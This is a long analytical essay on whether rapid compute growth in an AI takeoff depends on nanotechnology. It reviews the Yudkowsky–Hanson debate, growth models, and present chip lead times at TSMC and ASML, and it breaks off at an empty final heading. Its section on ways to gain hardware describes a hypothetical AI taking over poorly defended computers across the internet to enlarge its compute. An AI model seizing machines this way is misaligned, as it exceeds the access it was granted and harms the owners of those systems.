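# Does fast hardware improvement in an AI takeoff require nanotechnology?

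## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many writers on the subject expect AI systems to do much of the work during that period by writing better AI software, and perhaps also by designing better computer chips or running the factories that make them. But chip production is slow to expand, because a company needs years to build and equip a new fab, a factory that prints circuits onto discs of silicon. Some writers therefore claim that computing hardware can improve fast during a takeoff only if AI first obtains nanotechnology, meaning machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules according to a design.

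Whether the claim is true depends heavily on what terms such as "nanotechnology" and "fast" mean. "Nanotechnology" can also refer to products already on sale, and people have used "fast" to mean anything from minutes to several years.

### Takeoff, compute and hardware leverage

The idea of a takeoff goes back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could produce a more capable one. He called this an "intelligence explosion". *Hard Takeoff* (2008), an essay by Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, describes a very abrupt version.

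Authors disagree about when a takeoff begins and ends, which makes their figures hard to compare. Tom Davidson, who built one of the more detailed models, measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could automate 100%. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay whose author is more conservative about takeoff speeds, gives Davidson's median as 2.9 years, with an 80% confidence interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks is still well short of a human worker, so part of those 2.9 years would pass before AI reached roughly human ability.

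Compute is the amount of calculation available to train and run AI systems. Developers can use extra compute for a larger training run, which tends to yield a more capable system, or to run more copies of a system they already have. Better software has a similar effect, because a more efficient algorithm gets the same result from less calculation. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, therefore measures gains from compute and software in one unit, "effective compute". If a better algorithm halves the calculation a result requires, effective compute doubles on the same chips. Hardware leverage is the part of the gain in AI capability that comes from more or better chips.

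Multiplying effective compute by a small factor makes little difference on this scale. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Forethought uses. If the past relationship between compute and ability holds, Forethought's own conversion implies that a step like the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4 corresponds to roughly a thousandfold increase. Doubling the world's stock of AI chips would be a large industrial feat, but it would add only about as much effective compute as a few months of recent progress.

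The claim is only about hardware leverage. Yudkowsky called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor" in a hard takeoff. If he is right, AI could improve quickly through better software while the chip industry moves at its usual pace. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software progress could sustain its own acceleration. Someone could therefore accept that fast hardware improvement requires nanotechnology and still expect a takeoff that lasts only weeks.

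### Four ways to gain hardware leverage

The simplest way for an AI to improve its hardware is to obtain more existing chips, which doesn't require building anything. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents additional ones. He guesses that a 10,000-fold increase in computing power might yield only a tenfold increase in the speed of self-improvement, but thinks this could still be enough to start runaway growth in a stalled system. The gain ends when the AI is using all the chips it can reach.

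AI could also design better chips for existing production lines. Forethought points out that a chip designer such as Nvidia can often put a new design into production without delay, because the fab and its machines don't change. Making a large stock of the new chips still takes many months.

Building more production lines takes much more work. It requires mining and transporting raw materials, constructing the fab, and manufacturing the machines inside it. These include EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns and which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A new process node, or generation of chipmaking technology, falls between a new design and a new factory, because it improves the quality of the chips but involves some of the delay of building a factory. If ASML's engineers improve an EUV machine, for example, someone must build the improved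 machine and install it in a fab before it can print chips.

The remaining possibility is a new way of making computers without a fab, and nanotechnology is the leading candidate. In his book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed production systems that could double their own capital stock in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. At that rate, they would grow a thousandfold in ten doublings, or a little over a day. These are calculations about machines nobody has built. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed the field in 2015, it found no scientific consensus that such machines are feasible even in principle.

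The claim mainly concerns the last two of these, new production lines and a new way of making computers. Renting a data centre or redesigning a circuit requires no nanotechnology. The dispute is over whether, once those gains run out, more fabs could be built in time or only a different kind of factory could. The claim therefore assumes that the easier gains are too small or too slow. If existing chips and new designs together yielded a very large gain, hardware leverage would grow fast without nanotechnology, and the claim would fail regardless of how quickly fabs could be built.

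Forethought instead divides the subject by feedback loop. In each loop, AI does some of the work of improving AI, and the improved AI then does more of it.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay at present |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | About three months to train a new leading model, less for refinements after training |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, ASML and the chip manufacturer TSMC | Months to bring new technology into fabs, then many months to print the chips |
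| Chip production | All the labour of building and running fabs, down to the mining, with robots for the physical part | Years to build new fabs |

The software loop doesn't directly contribute to hardware leverage. The chip technology loop includes new chip designs for existing production lines and ASML's research on new machines, though that research takes much longer to have an effect. Building more production lines is part of the chip production loop. Buying up existing chips is a one-off gain rather than a loop.

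Nanotechnology doesn't fit neatly into any one row of the table, because inventing it would be research, like the work in the chip technology loop, but its appeal is in production. Its factories could build more factories in hours, while the chip industry now needs years. Forethought expects all the delays to shrink as AI improves, and nanotechnology is one way the longest delay might shrink. Much of the argument over the claim is about whether anything else could shorten that delay enough.

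### What counts as nanotechnology

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a government research programme, defines "nanotechnology" as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), another edition of the Open Philanthropy review, quotes this definition, which is broad enough to include the chip industry. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008), an essay on what a group with advanced nanotechnology could do, pointed out that same year that every processor on the market could be called a nanocomputer, since manufacturers were moving from 45-nanometre to 32-nanometre processes.

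A fab, however, lays down materials in layers and prints patterns into them, so the position of any single atom is largely a matter of chance rather than design. Better printing at a smaller scale would still be chipmaking, because it would not place atoms to design. The Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, a glossary from a non-profit that promotes the field, contrasts devices made of discrete molecular parts with the "continuous materials" of present semiconductor devices.

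In this claim, "nanotechnology" means atomically precise manufacturing. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013) defines this as a production technology that guides the motion of reactive molecules to build progressively larger components and systems. The version in *Nanosystems* would position those molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a small atom, and would assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. Popular accounts often describe this as building "atom by atom", which Drexler considers technically inaccurate. He also told Open Philanthropy that the concept does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. Critics have often criticised that broader idea, which people associate with his first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and it is unclear how far their objections apply to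 atomically precise manufacturing as defined here.

Most of what laboratories and companies now sell or publish as nanotechnology is not atomically precise manufacturing. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler said that the word often refers to largely unrelated materials science and to the fabrication of very small devices. Carbon nanotubes are nanotechnology in this everyday sense, and so is DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold into designed shapes. Open Philanthropy's review excludes both from atomically precise manufacturing because neither lets anyone programme a machine to manufacture large objects.

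Hardware leverage requires volume as well as precision. IBM researchers once used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell out the company's name in individual atoms, but they produced only three letters. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* includes volume in its definition of "advanced nanotechnology", which must make many kinds of product from small molecules cheaply, well and very quickly. For the claim about AI takeoff, those products must include computers, and probably more nanofactories.

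### "Precondition" and "fast"

Calling nanotechnology a precondition might mean that it is strictly necessary, so that no other route to fast hardware improvement could work. A single workable alternative would refute this, even if it were so expensive that nobody would choose it. This position is hard to defend because it rules out even production methods that no one has thought of yet.

A more modest view is that nanotechnology is probably necessary because the other routes, though possible, would each most likely take too long. Assessing this view requires evidence about how long fabs take to build, how much of that time AI could remove, how quickly robots could build industry, and how hard nanotechnology would be to develop. There is very little evidence on the last point. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes defining a technology, stating how many AI workers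 there are and how capable they are, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. It can name only one public example of such work, which concerns solar power.

Nanotechnology might instead be only the fastest route to rapid hardware improvement. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a sequence that begins with AI directing human workers, before autonomous robot factories or nanotechnology exist. It tentatively estimates that with abundant AI labour and current physical technology, the number of robots might double in about a year. Advanced nanotechnology could shorten that time. In that case nanotechnology speeds up a process that is already under way, so calling it a "precondition" is wrong unless a doubling time of about a year counts as slow.

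"Fast" needs defining first, since the main positions use three different timescales: weeks, about a year, and several years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used another scale, described in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*. On his scale, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one can be over in minutes. A takeoff of about a year is therefore only moderate, though a thousandfold gain in a year would be extremely fast for the chip industry.

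A timescale for hardware improvement can refer to either the wait before new hardware appears or the doubling time once it does. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because building things takes time, and ends with doublings every few months or less. Drexler's nanofactories would be a more extreme case, since they might take many years to develop and then double in hours. A stock of robots that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years and about a thousandfold in ten. Hardware counts as improving fast within a given period only if the wait and enough doublings to matter both fit inside that period.

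The answer can depend on what period "fast" refers to. If it means weeks, today's manufacturing is too slow, since even a new chip design for an existing production line takes many months to print. Without nanotechnology, only existing chips could help. Nanofactories might work quickly enough, but unless they already existed, AI would have to invent and build them within the same few weeks. If "fast" means about a year, new chip designs could help, but new fabs could help only if AI cut years from their construction.

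In a takeoff lasting several years, fabs and robot-built industry both become serious alternatives to nanotechnology. This weakens the case for the strict reading of "precondition", although AI also has longer to develop nanotechnology. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whom Epoch AI quotes, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to reach technologies such as molecular nanotechnology a year or two after they start work. If she is right, nanotechnology would come too late for a takeoff lasting weeks but in time to matter in one lasting several years, though the first new fabs might follow soon after.

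## Why would fast hardware improvement depend on a new way of making things?

An AI that designs a better chip cannot run on it until someone manufactures it. The argument that fast hardware improvement needs nanotechnology combines this ordinary fact with stronger assumptions about how manufacturing works:

1. Once AI systems are using all the chips they can reach, any further hardware leverage has to come from manufacturing more chips or better ones.
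2. The present way of making chips involves delays that faster or cleverer thinking cannot shorten by much.
3. Only a different kind of manufacturing would remove those delays, and nanotechnology is the only serious candidate.
4. Therefore, hardware can improve fast during a takeoff only if AI first obtains nanotechnology.

Further hardware gains require manufacturing almost by definition, but this matters little if existing chips are enough for a fast takeoff, as they are for the imaginary AI in Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff*. Whether they are enough depends on how many AI chips exist, what share of them one system could use, and how much more work better software could get out of them.

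The premise about delays is a factual claim about the chip industry. Testing it requires knowing how much time now passes between a finished design and a large stock of chips, and how much of that time AI could eliminate. Part of the delay comes from decisions and debugging, which faster thinking could shorten, and part from physical work such as pouring concrete, shipping machines and processing wafers.

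The premise about nanotechnology is the most ambitious of the three because it rules out every other method. Evidence on how quickly factory-building robots could multiply is therefore directly relevant. Evidence on nanotechnology is also directly relevant, because nanotechnology would have to arrive in time and, within physical limits, make computers much better or much more plentiful.

The argument also casts doubt on whether nanotechnology could make a fast takeoff possible. Inventing it would take laboratory experiments, which have their own delays. If thought can do little to shorten the delays in chipmaking, it may do little to shorten these either. It could then still be true that fast hardware improvement requires nanotechnology, but hardware would not improve fast, because nanotechnology would not arrive in time.

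### Engineers who run on their own chips

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson online about how quickly AI could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange. One of the essays, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), contains a simple model of chip progress that assumes every delay shrinks as computers improve. This assumption contradicts the premise about delays.

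The model starts from Moore's law, which Yudkowsky took to mean that computer speed doubles every eighteen months. (A commenter pointed out that the law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, and that extra transistors don't automatically make a computer faster.) Engineers already use computers to design chips, but Yudkowsky doubted that faster computers speed up this work much. He guessed that if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had sealed computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling would take something like seventeen months instead of eighteen. If they had to use computers from ten years in the past, he guessed it would take nineteen.

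These were an outsider's guesses. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on machines from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at a tolerable cost, but said that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

He then supposed that the engineers are software, digital copies of human minds that run on the chips their factories produce. Each doubling of chip speed doubles how fast they think and work. A doubling still takes 18 months of the engineers' own time, but in calendar time the first takes 18 months, the second 9, and the third 4.5. An infinite series of doublings would take only 36 months.

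In symbols, let t be calendar time, y the amount of time the engineers have experienced, and s the speed of their chips. Moore's law makes speed an exponential function of the time engineers have spent on research, so in suitable units s = e^y. The engineers experience time at a rate equal to the speed of their chips, so

dy/dt = s = e^y

Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrating both sides gives

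y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, both y and s grow without limit. With a doubling time of eighteen months, the unit of time is about 26 months, and the explosion comes 26 months after the start rather than 36. The two figures differ because the equation makes the engineers faster continuously, whereas in the series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months they wait for a complete doubling before they move to the new chips.

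The curve must flatten somewhere because, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, nobody can do infinite computation in finite time. He also wrote that the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". He meant it to show how much more a repeated feedback loop changes a growth curve than a single improvement does. If these engineers were given chips from six doublings ahead, they would progress 64 times as fast in calendar time, whereas he expected that giving today's Intel similar chips would change very little.

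The model depends on much more than fast engineers. Yudkowsky assumed that everyone else runs on the same chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories. He assumed that chip technology has not yet reached its physical limits, and that the simulated minds can go faster even if new chips offer more parallel processing rather than higher speed. In the model, the minds become faster but not smarter, which he thought left out the most interesting part of an intelligence explosion. He also assumed that robotics keeps pace with computing and gives the engineers "fast manipulators and fast sensors".

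The assumption about robotics matters most to the claim about nanotechnology. Engineers who think a thousand times faster than humans would gain little if their furnaces, cranes and lorries ran at the old speed, because they would spend nearly all of their time waiting. Yudkowsky offered a variant of the model for this case. If the speed of sensors and manipulators limits research, he wrote, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead of the chips'. If sensors and manipulators don't improve at all, research proceeds at its old calendar pace however fast the engineers think, and chip speed goes back to doubling every eighteen months.

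Another of his examples compares a shortage of ideas with a shortage of finished hardware. If chip progress stalls until engineers make a breakthrough that takes ten years of research, engineers who live and work at 64 times human speed will get there in about eight calendar weeks. But if progress stalls because construction takes ten calendar years, the stall lasts ten years for everyone.

Hanson complained in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and left out items found in even the simplest standard growth models. He didn't list them there, but physical capital, which includes fabs, is a standard one. He added that factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky agreed that the outcome depends on the shape of the research curve, and that a process that feeds back into itself would slow down if its returns were weak enough.

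### Adding a fixed delay

A small change to the model shows how much the physical work matters. Suppose each doubling of chip speed requires some thinking time, which halves with each doubling, and some building and processing time, which stays constant. The first doubling takes eighteen months in every row below, and the rows differ only in how those months are split between thinking and physical work. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real lead times.

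| Fixed months per doubling | Months of thinking in the first doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 36 months | About a day |
| 1 | 17 | 44 months | About 1 month |
| 3 | 15 | 60 months | About 3 months |
| 6 | 12 | 84 months | About 6 months |
| 12 | 6 | 132 months | About 12 months |

Ten doublings multiply speed about a thousandfold. At a steady eighteen months each, they would take fifteen years. If all of the work is thinking, the feedback loop cuts this to three years. If twelve of the eighteen months are fixed, the loop cuts it only to eleven years, because after the first few doublings the engineers have almost no thinking time left to save. Even if they needed no thinking time at all, ten doublings would take ten years.

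For ten doublings to fit into one year, the fixed part of each must average no more than about five weeks, even if thinking takes no time. For ten doublings to fit into ten weeks, it must average no more than a week. Whether nanotechnology is necessary depends on whether any other kind of manufacturing could make the fixed part that short.

The example may be too pessimistic because it assumes that engineers must build each generation before they can design the next. If they could instead design all ten generations on paper, with six months of thought each at their original speed, and then build only the last, they would need 60 months of thinking and 12 of building. That makes 72 months instead of 132. How far real engineers could skip ahead depends on how much they learn from building and testing. Yudkowsky's research curve includes the time that engineers spend "experimenting and building"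 as well as thinking, which suggests that they couldn't skip very far.

The example also allows only one doubling per building period. The gain could be larger, because a fixed delay limits only how often better hardware arrives. If every twelve-month wait brought a tenfold gain, hardware would improve a thousandfold in three years. So someone could accept that a fab will always take a year or more to build and still expect rapid growth, provided that each round of building brought a large enough gain.

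### Factories that contain their own supply chain

In *Total Nano Domination*, an earlier essay in the debate, Yudkowsky explained why nanotechnology might avoid these delays. His reasons concern supply chains more than precision. A firm that improves one product still depends on other firms for its equipment, materials and electricity, and can't improve those by itself. A machine that builds with atoms would need far fewer suppliers, because it could use the atoms around it as ready-made parts. If it could also make solar cells, it could power itself. It could then copy itself without waiting for deliveries.

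He contrasted this with the computing industry, where bringing an advance to market meant building a new factory. A laboratory result showing a 50% improvement was therefore just another item of technology news. If nanotechnology could rebuild everything at once, he argued, the same result could set off an international military crisis.

The essay also imagines that advanced nanotechnology already exists when one team produces the first digital copies of researchers that can do useful work. Because computers made with nanotechnology would be so powerful, he wrote, the copies might run at 10,000 times human speed from the start. One calendar hour would then give them more than a year of working time, in which they might raise their speed to 100,000 times human. The next hour would give them more than eleven years, and they might reach a million times human speed. A team fifty minutes ahead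 of its rivals would have almost a year of extra research.

If the copies came before nanotechnology, on computers that ran them at only a hundredth of human speed, the first team would have no special advantage. The scenario therefore gets nearly all its speed from the hardware, though it would not need much of it. In the comments, Yudkowsky guessed that about a cubic metre of this hardware and a megawatt of electricity could run enough copies to outnumber a large group of human researchers.

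None of these numbers comes from an engineering calculation. Yudkowsky didn't derive the factor of 10,000. He offered the scenario to show how unstable a race between such teams would be, and wrote that he did not really believe in it. A commenter asked how much calculation a cubic centimetre of nanocomputer could perform, but got no figure in reply.

Removing manufacturing delays would still leave design delays. Yudkowsky thought that Drexler's *Nanosystems* made conservative assumptions everywhere he could check except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet making software work still takes enormous effort. Some research would also be slow because experiments need time to gather data, however fast the researchers think. One commenter asked whether faster-thinking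 researchers would get results any sooner from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

### The worldwide division of labour

Hanson thought that self-sufficient factories were implausible for economic reasons. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), parts of which he reposted directly after *Total Nano Domination*, had already argued that futurists expect far too much autarky, or economic independence, from future technology. People became rich by specialising and trading, he argued, and a modern product contains parts and materials from all over the world. Shipping them costs much less than the world gains from having each place do what it does best. Even shrinking chips, which keeps getting harder, depends on a growing world economy that can afford to spend more on it.

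Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed in similar terms about Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart led a team that built software tools partly to help itself build better tools. The team produced a working hypertext system and gave a famous demonstration in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. In his chapters of Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson explains this by saying that tools become effective only through thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky pointed out that Engelbart still got his chips and electricity from other companies, so his team could improve only a small part of what it depended on. But he doubted that having its own chip factory would have been enough to set off runaway growth.

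*Dreams of Autarky* also separates atomic-scale control over matter from complete automation, two things that people tend to conflate when they talk about nanofactories. With complete automation, a single device could take any design and work out how to produce it, including quality control, waste management and error recovery. Hanson estimated that manufacturing as a whole accounted for about 15% of GDP, and physical capital for manufacturing for about 5%. Atomic control directly promises to make only the physical capital cheap. Making nearly all of manufacturing cheap would also require complete automation, which he thought needed much more advanced artificial intelligence than anyone had.

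During an AI takeoff, that intelligence would exist by assumption, which removes much of Hanson's objection to the self-sufficient factory. But it also casts doubt on the premise that only nanotechnology could remove the delays. If complete automation is a large part of a nanofactory's appeal, AI could bring some of the same benefit to factories that use ordinary methods. It is hard to judge how much from Hanson's percentages, because they measure cost and the claim is about time. A fab could be a tiny part of the world economy and still take years to build.

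The early stages described in *The Industrial Explosion* rely on ordinary methods of this kind. Directing human workers better raises output only moderately, because people can only work so efficiently. Further demand for physical labour then encourages the development of robots that can replace them. If those robots could build fabs and chipmaking machines quickly enough, fast hardware improvement would not depend on a new way of making things.

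Some people take living things as evidence that physical production can grow extremely fast, since a population of fruit flies can double in days. Epoch AI accepts that physical things can double that quickly, but considers the flies weak evidence about what AI could achieve. The example doesn't clearly favour either side of this dispute. Flies are not products of nanotechnology as defined here, so they show that fast growth is possible without it. But they grow by assembling molecules inside cells, which is closer to a nanofactory than to a fab, and they don't make computer chips.

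Hanson's emphasis on interdependence also lends some support to the premise about delays. If chips depend on a worldwide network of specialists, making many more chips means expanding the whole network, and the slowest essential supplier can hold up all the others. ASML is an obvious candidate because it is the only maker of EUV machines. A factory that made its own parts would avoid this problem, which is the advantage Yudkowsky saw in it.

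But Hanson was mainly arguing against the idea that one small group could outgrow everyone else. A takeoff that spread through the whole economy could keep the division of labour and still be fast. He noted that the world economy doubled about every 200,000 years before farming began, about every 1,000 years between the start of farming and the industrial revolution, and about every fifteen years over the last century or so. He thought a further acceleration was "not crazy to imagine".

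### A break in the continuity of manufacturing

The argument came up again around 2023, when two users of the online forum LessWrong discussed a takeoff projection that one of them had made with Davidson's model. Open Philanthropy's report on the model gives a best guess that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. The model then simulates how long effective compute would take to grow by that much.

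The other participant asked why the projected hardware takeoff was so slow, at only a millionfold growth in four years. That is one doubling every 2.4 months on average, far faster than Moore's law, although the participant found it confusing that the projection measured hardware in dollars. They expected the hardware takeoff to come a little later and be faster, because nanotechnology "breaks manufacturing tech level continuity". In ordinary industry, each generation of machines makes the parts for the next, so a design for a much better machine is of little use until the tools to build it exist. The participant thought nanotechnology would let theoretical research turn directly into products. Industry might then go from present-day fabs to something on the scale of taking the moon apart, with no stage of industrial development in between.

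The person who had made the projection largely agreed, saying that the model would no longer apply once AI was strongly superhuman. In the projection this happened by mid-2027, and the person expected that by then the whole economy would be racing towards nanotechnology or might already have it. The person also suspected that the model overestimated how quickly the economy could turn advances in AI into more and better hardware. Neither participant offered a calculation or explained how the first nanofactory would be built, so the exchange records what two people expected and is not independent evidence for it.

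Nanotechnology could also arrive gradually. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky pointed out that self-replication comes in degrees. A factory might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, 90% or 99%, and still need "one last expensive computer chip" from outside. He used this to explain why no country would necessarily gain a sudden advantage. The missing chip matters even more for hardware leverage, because if a nanofactory could make everything except computer chips, AI would still have to wait for fabs to produce them.

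The LessWrong commenter came closer than Yudkowsky in *Total Nano Domination* or Hanson in *Dreams of Autarky* to saying that fast hardware improvement needs nanotechnology, but claimed only that nanotechnology would make a hardware takeoff faster. The commenter complained that a millionfold gain in four years was too slow, though by most standards that would be very fast.

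## How long does it take to turn a new design into large numbers of chips?

If a fab already has a suitable production line, chips of a new design can reach data centres roughly nine to eighteen months after engineers finish the design. A new fab takes about three years to deliver its first chips and four or five to reach full volume. A new process node takes five to seven years. Chipmakers publish these longer durations but much less about masks, wafer processing and packaging, so the figures for those steps are approximate.

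### From a design to working chips

Engineers decide what a chip should do, describe its circuits in code, and turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires. They also spend much of their time on verification, checking in simulation that the circuits behave as intended. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how governments could slow computing by regulating fabs, quotes a 2005 study by Brown and Linden on Intel's Pentium 4, which had 42 million transistors and took hundreds of engineers five years to design. The study also found that each extra million transistors raised verification hours by 90%, but logic design hours by only 17%. Those rates can't have continued, because a large AI chip now has tens of billions of transistors, but verification is still a large part of the work.

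A company revising an existing chip can reuse much of the old design, which might cut the work to a year or two. It also has to arrange production long before the design is ready. TSMC said in a statement on SemiWiki that its customers now work with it at least two to three years in advance because process technology has become more complex.

Once the layout is final, a mask maker writes the pattern for each layer onto a plate called a mask, which works rather like a photographic negative. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and a full set takes several weeks to make. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a consultant's 2012 estimate that correcting a mistake in a complex 14 nm chip and making the chip again would cost $20 million to $50 million. A correction also adds months, because the new version has to go through the fab again.

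In the fab, machines repeatedly coat the wafers, print a pattern, etch it and clean the surface. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of these steps, which takes about three or four months. TSMC's inventory provides a rough check on this figure. Its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports 80 days of inventory at the end of March 2026, and its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports 87 days three months later. These numbers are consistent with a process that takes about three months, although inventory days are an inexact measure of processing time because they include raw materials and finished wafers, and count half-processed wafers at less than their final cost.

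Ten successive doublings of chip speed in a year would leave only about five weeks for each, and this step alone takes longer than that.

The yield, or the share of chips on a finished wafer that work, starts low on a new process node and rises as engineers find the causes of defects. A redesign for a mature line avoids most of this early period of low yields, because the fab has already debugged the process. Even when yields are good, a new node takes time to account for much of a company's output. TSMC began high-volume production of 2 nm chips in the last quarter of 2025. They didn't appear in its revenue breakdown for the first quarter of 2026, but made up 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third.

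### Packaging, memory and power

An AI processor needs fast memory close to it. Advanced packaging mounts the two side by side on a shared base, and TSMC calls its main version CoWoS. Packaging and testing take perhaps two months if capacity is available, but there isn't enough capacity. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the packaging shortage was limiting his customers' growth, and that he welcomed a rival technology because it would meet some of the demand. TSMC planned to put 10% to 20% of its capital spending for the year into packaging, testing, mask making and similar work. New packaging methods also take a long time to bring into production. In April, TSMC was building a pilot line for one called CoPoS and expected production a couple of years later.

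The memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Memory companies make these chips in their own fabs, and a shortage of them can hold up finished processors. Early in 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected memory supply to be very tight for at least that year and probably longer, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, which suggests that buyers were willing to pay high prices. Memory makers are expanding, and ASML expected its memory-related equipment sales to rise by about 75% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). But HBM stacks also include a base chip that memory makers produce using TSMC's 3 nm process, so memory and processors partly compete for the same wafers.

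Technicians can install packaged chips within weeks if a data centre is ready for them. Building one and connecting it to enough electricity can take years, so operators have to start well before the chips exist. In January 2026 TSMC's managers told investors that the main cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's own wafers were the main bottleneck, according to Statementdog's summary of the call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

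TSMC has a strong interest in whether this is true, because customers with chips sitting in storage would soon order fewer. By October it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centres. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of that month's earnings call, TSMC reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. This is good evidence that electricity was not the tightest constraint in 2026, at least for TSMC's customers. It doesn't show that electricity supply would keep up if chip output grew several times faster.

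### Building and equipping a fab

In April 2026 Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, and that there are "no shortcuts". A new fab therefore reaches full output three to five years after the decision to build it.

Intel expected the construction of Fab 42 in Arizona to take about 10.5 million hours of labour, 24,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 21,000 tons of structural steel. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes Intel's description of a crane so large that it arrived in about 250 truckloads. Contractors also install clean rooms, which keep dust away from the wafers, and miles of pipes for ultrapure water.

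A fab starts volume production long after its building is finished. TSMC's second Arizona fab was structurally complete by April 2026, and workers were still moving in and installing equipment in October. Volume production should begin in the third quarter of 2027, at least fifteen months after construction ended. Engineers need this time to install the machines, adjust them to one another, and qualify the line, which means showing that it can make chips to the required standard.

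Some of TSMC's announced schedules look much shorter than Wei's rule. In October 2026 the company announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, fifteen to twenty months later. TSMC may have started preparing before the announcement, which can make construction look faster than it is. But the company probably does save time there, because it is experienced and already has a cluster of fabs in the area, with suppliers and trained staff nearby.

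TSMC also has quicker ways to increase output. It is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips, and adjusting its fabs to get more wafers from existing machines. Conversion doesn't need a new building, but it reduces the number of 5 nm chips the company can make.

### One supplier for the most advanced machines

A finished clean room is of little use without lithography machines. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML sold 17 EUV systems for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. The newest standard model can process 220 to 230 wafers an hour, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. But each wafer needs a separate exposure for every layer that uses EUV, so if a chip had twenty such layers, one machine running without a break could complete the EUV work on only about eleven wafers an hour.

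Chipmakers order these machines far ahead. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reported that most of the orders ASML received in the last quarter of 2025 were for 2027. At the time, ASML didn't expect its own supply to limit deliveries in 2026. It planned to ship more machines in the second half of the year, partly because customers' clean rooms were not yet ready. By October 2026, however, ASML said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and some customers were already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

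ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Both increases together would make capacity 69% higher than in 2026. ASML is now looking for ways to do more in 2028.

Chip output would grow more slowly than machine deliveries, because new machines add to a stock of older ones. Suppose that this year's deliveries equal a fifth of the existing stock and then grow by 30% a year. The stock would grow by 20% this year, about 22% next year and 23% the year after, and would take more than three years to double. Upgrades to installed machines would make output grow somewhat faster. ASML's servicing and upgrade business brought in about €400 million more than the company had forecast for the third quarter, largely because customers wanted higher productivity.

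ASML can't expand by itself. It has about 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The German firm Carl Zeiss is the only supplier of the optics for its EUV machines. According to a post on longform.social about the annual report, ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, and agreements from that year were meant to finance Zeiss's capital spending. This is an example of the interdependence that Hanson described. A chipmaker that doubled its budget overnight would still have to wait for ASML and Zeiss to expand.

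### Developing a new process node

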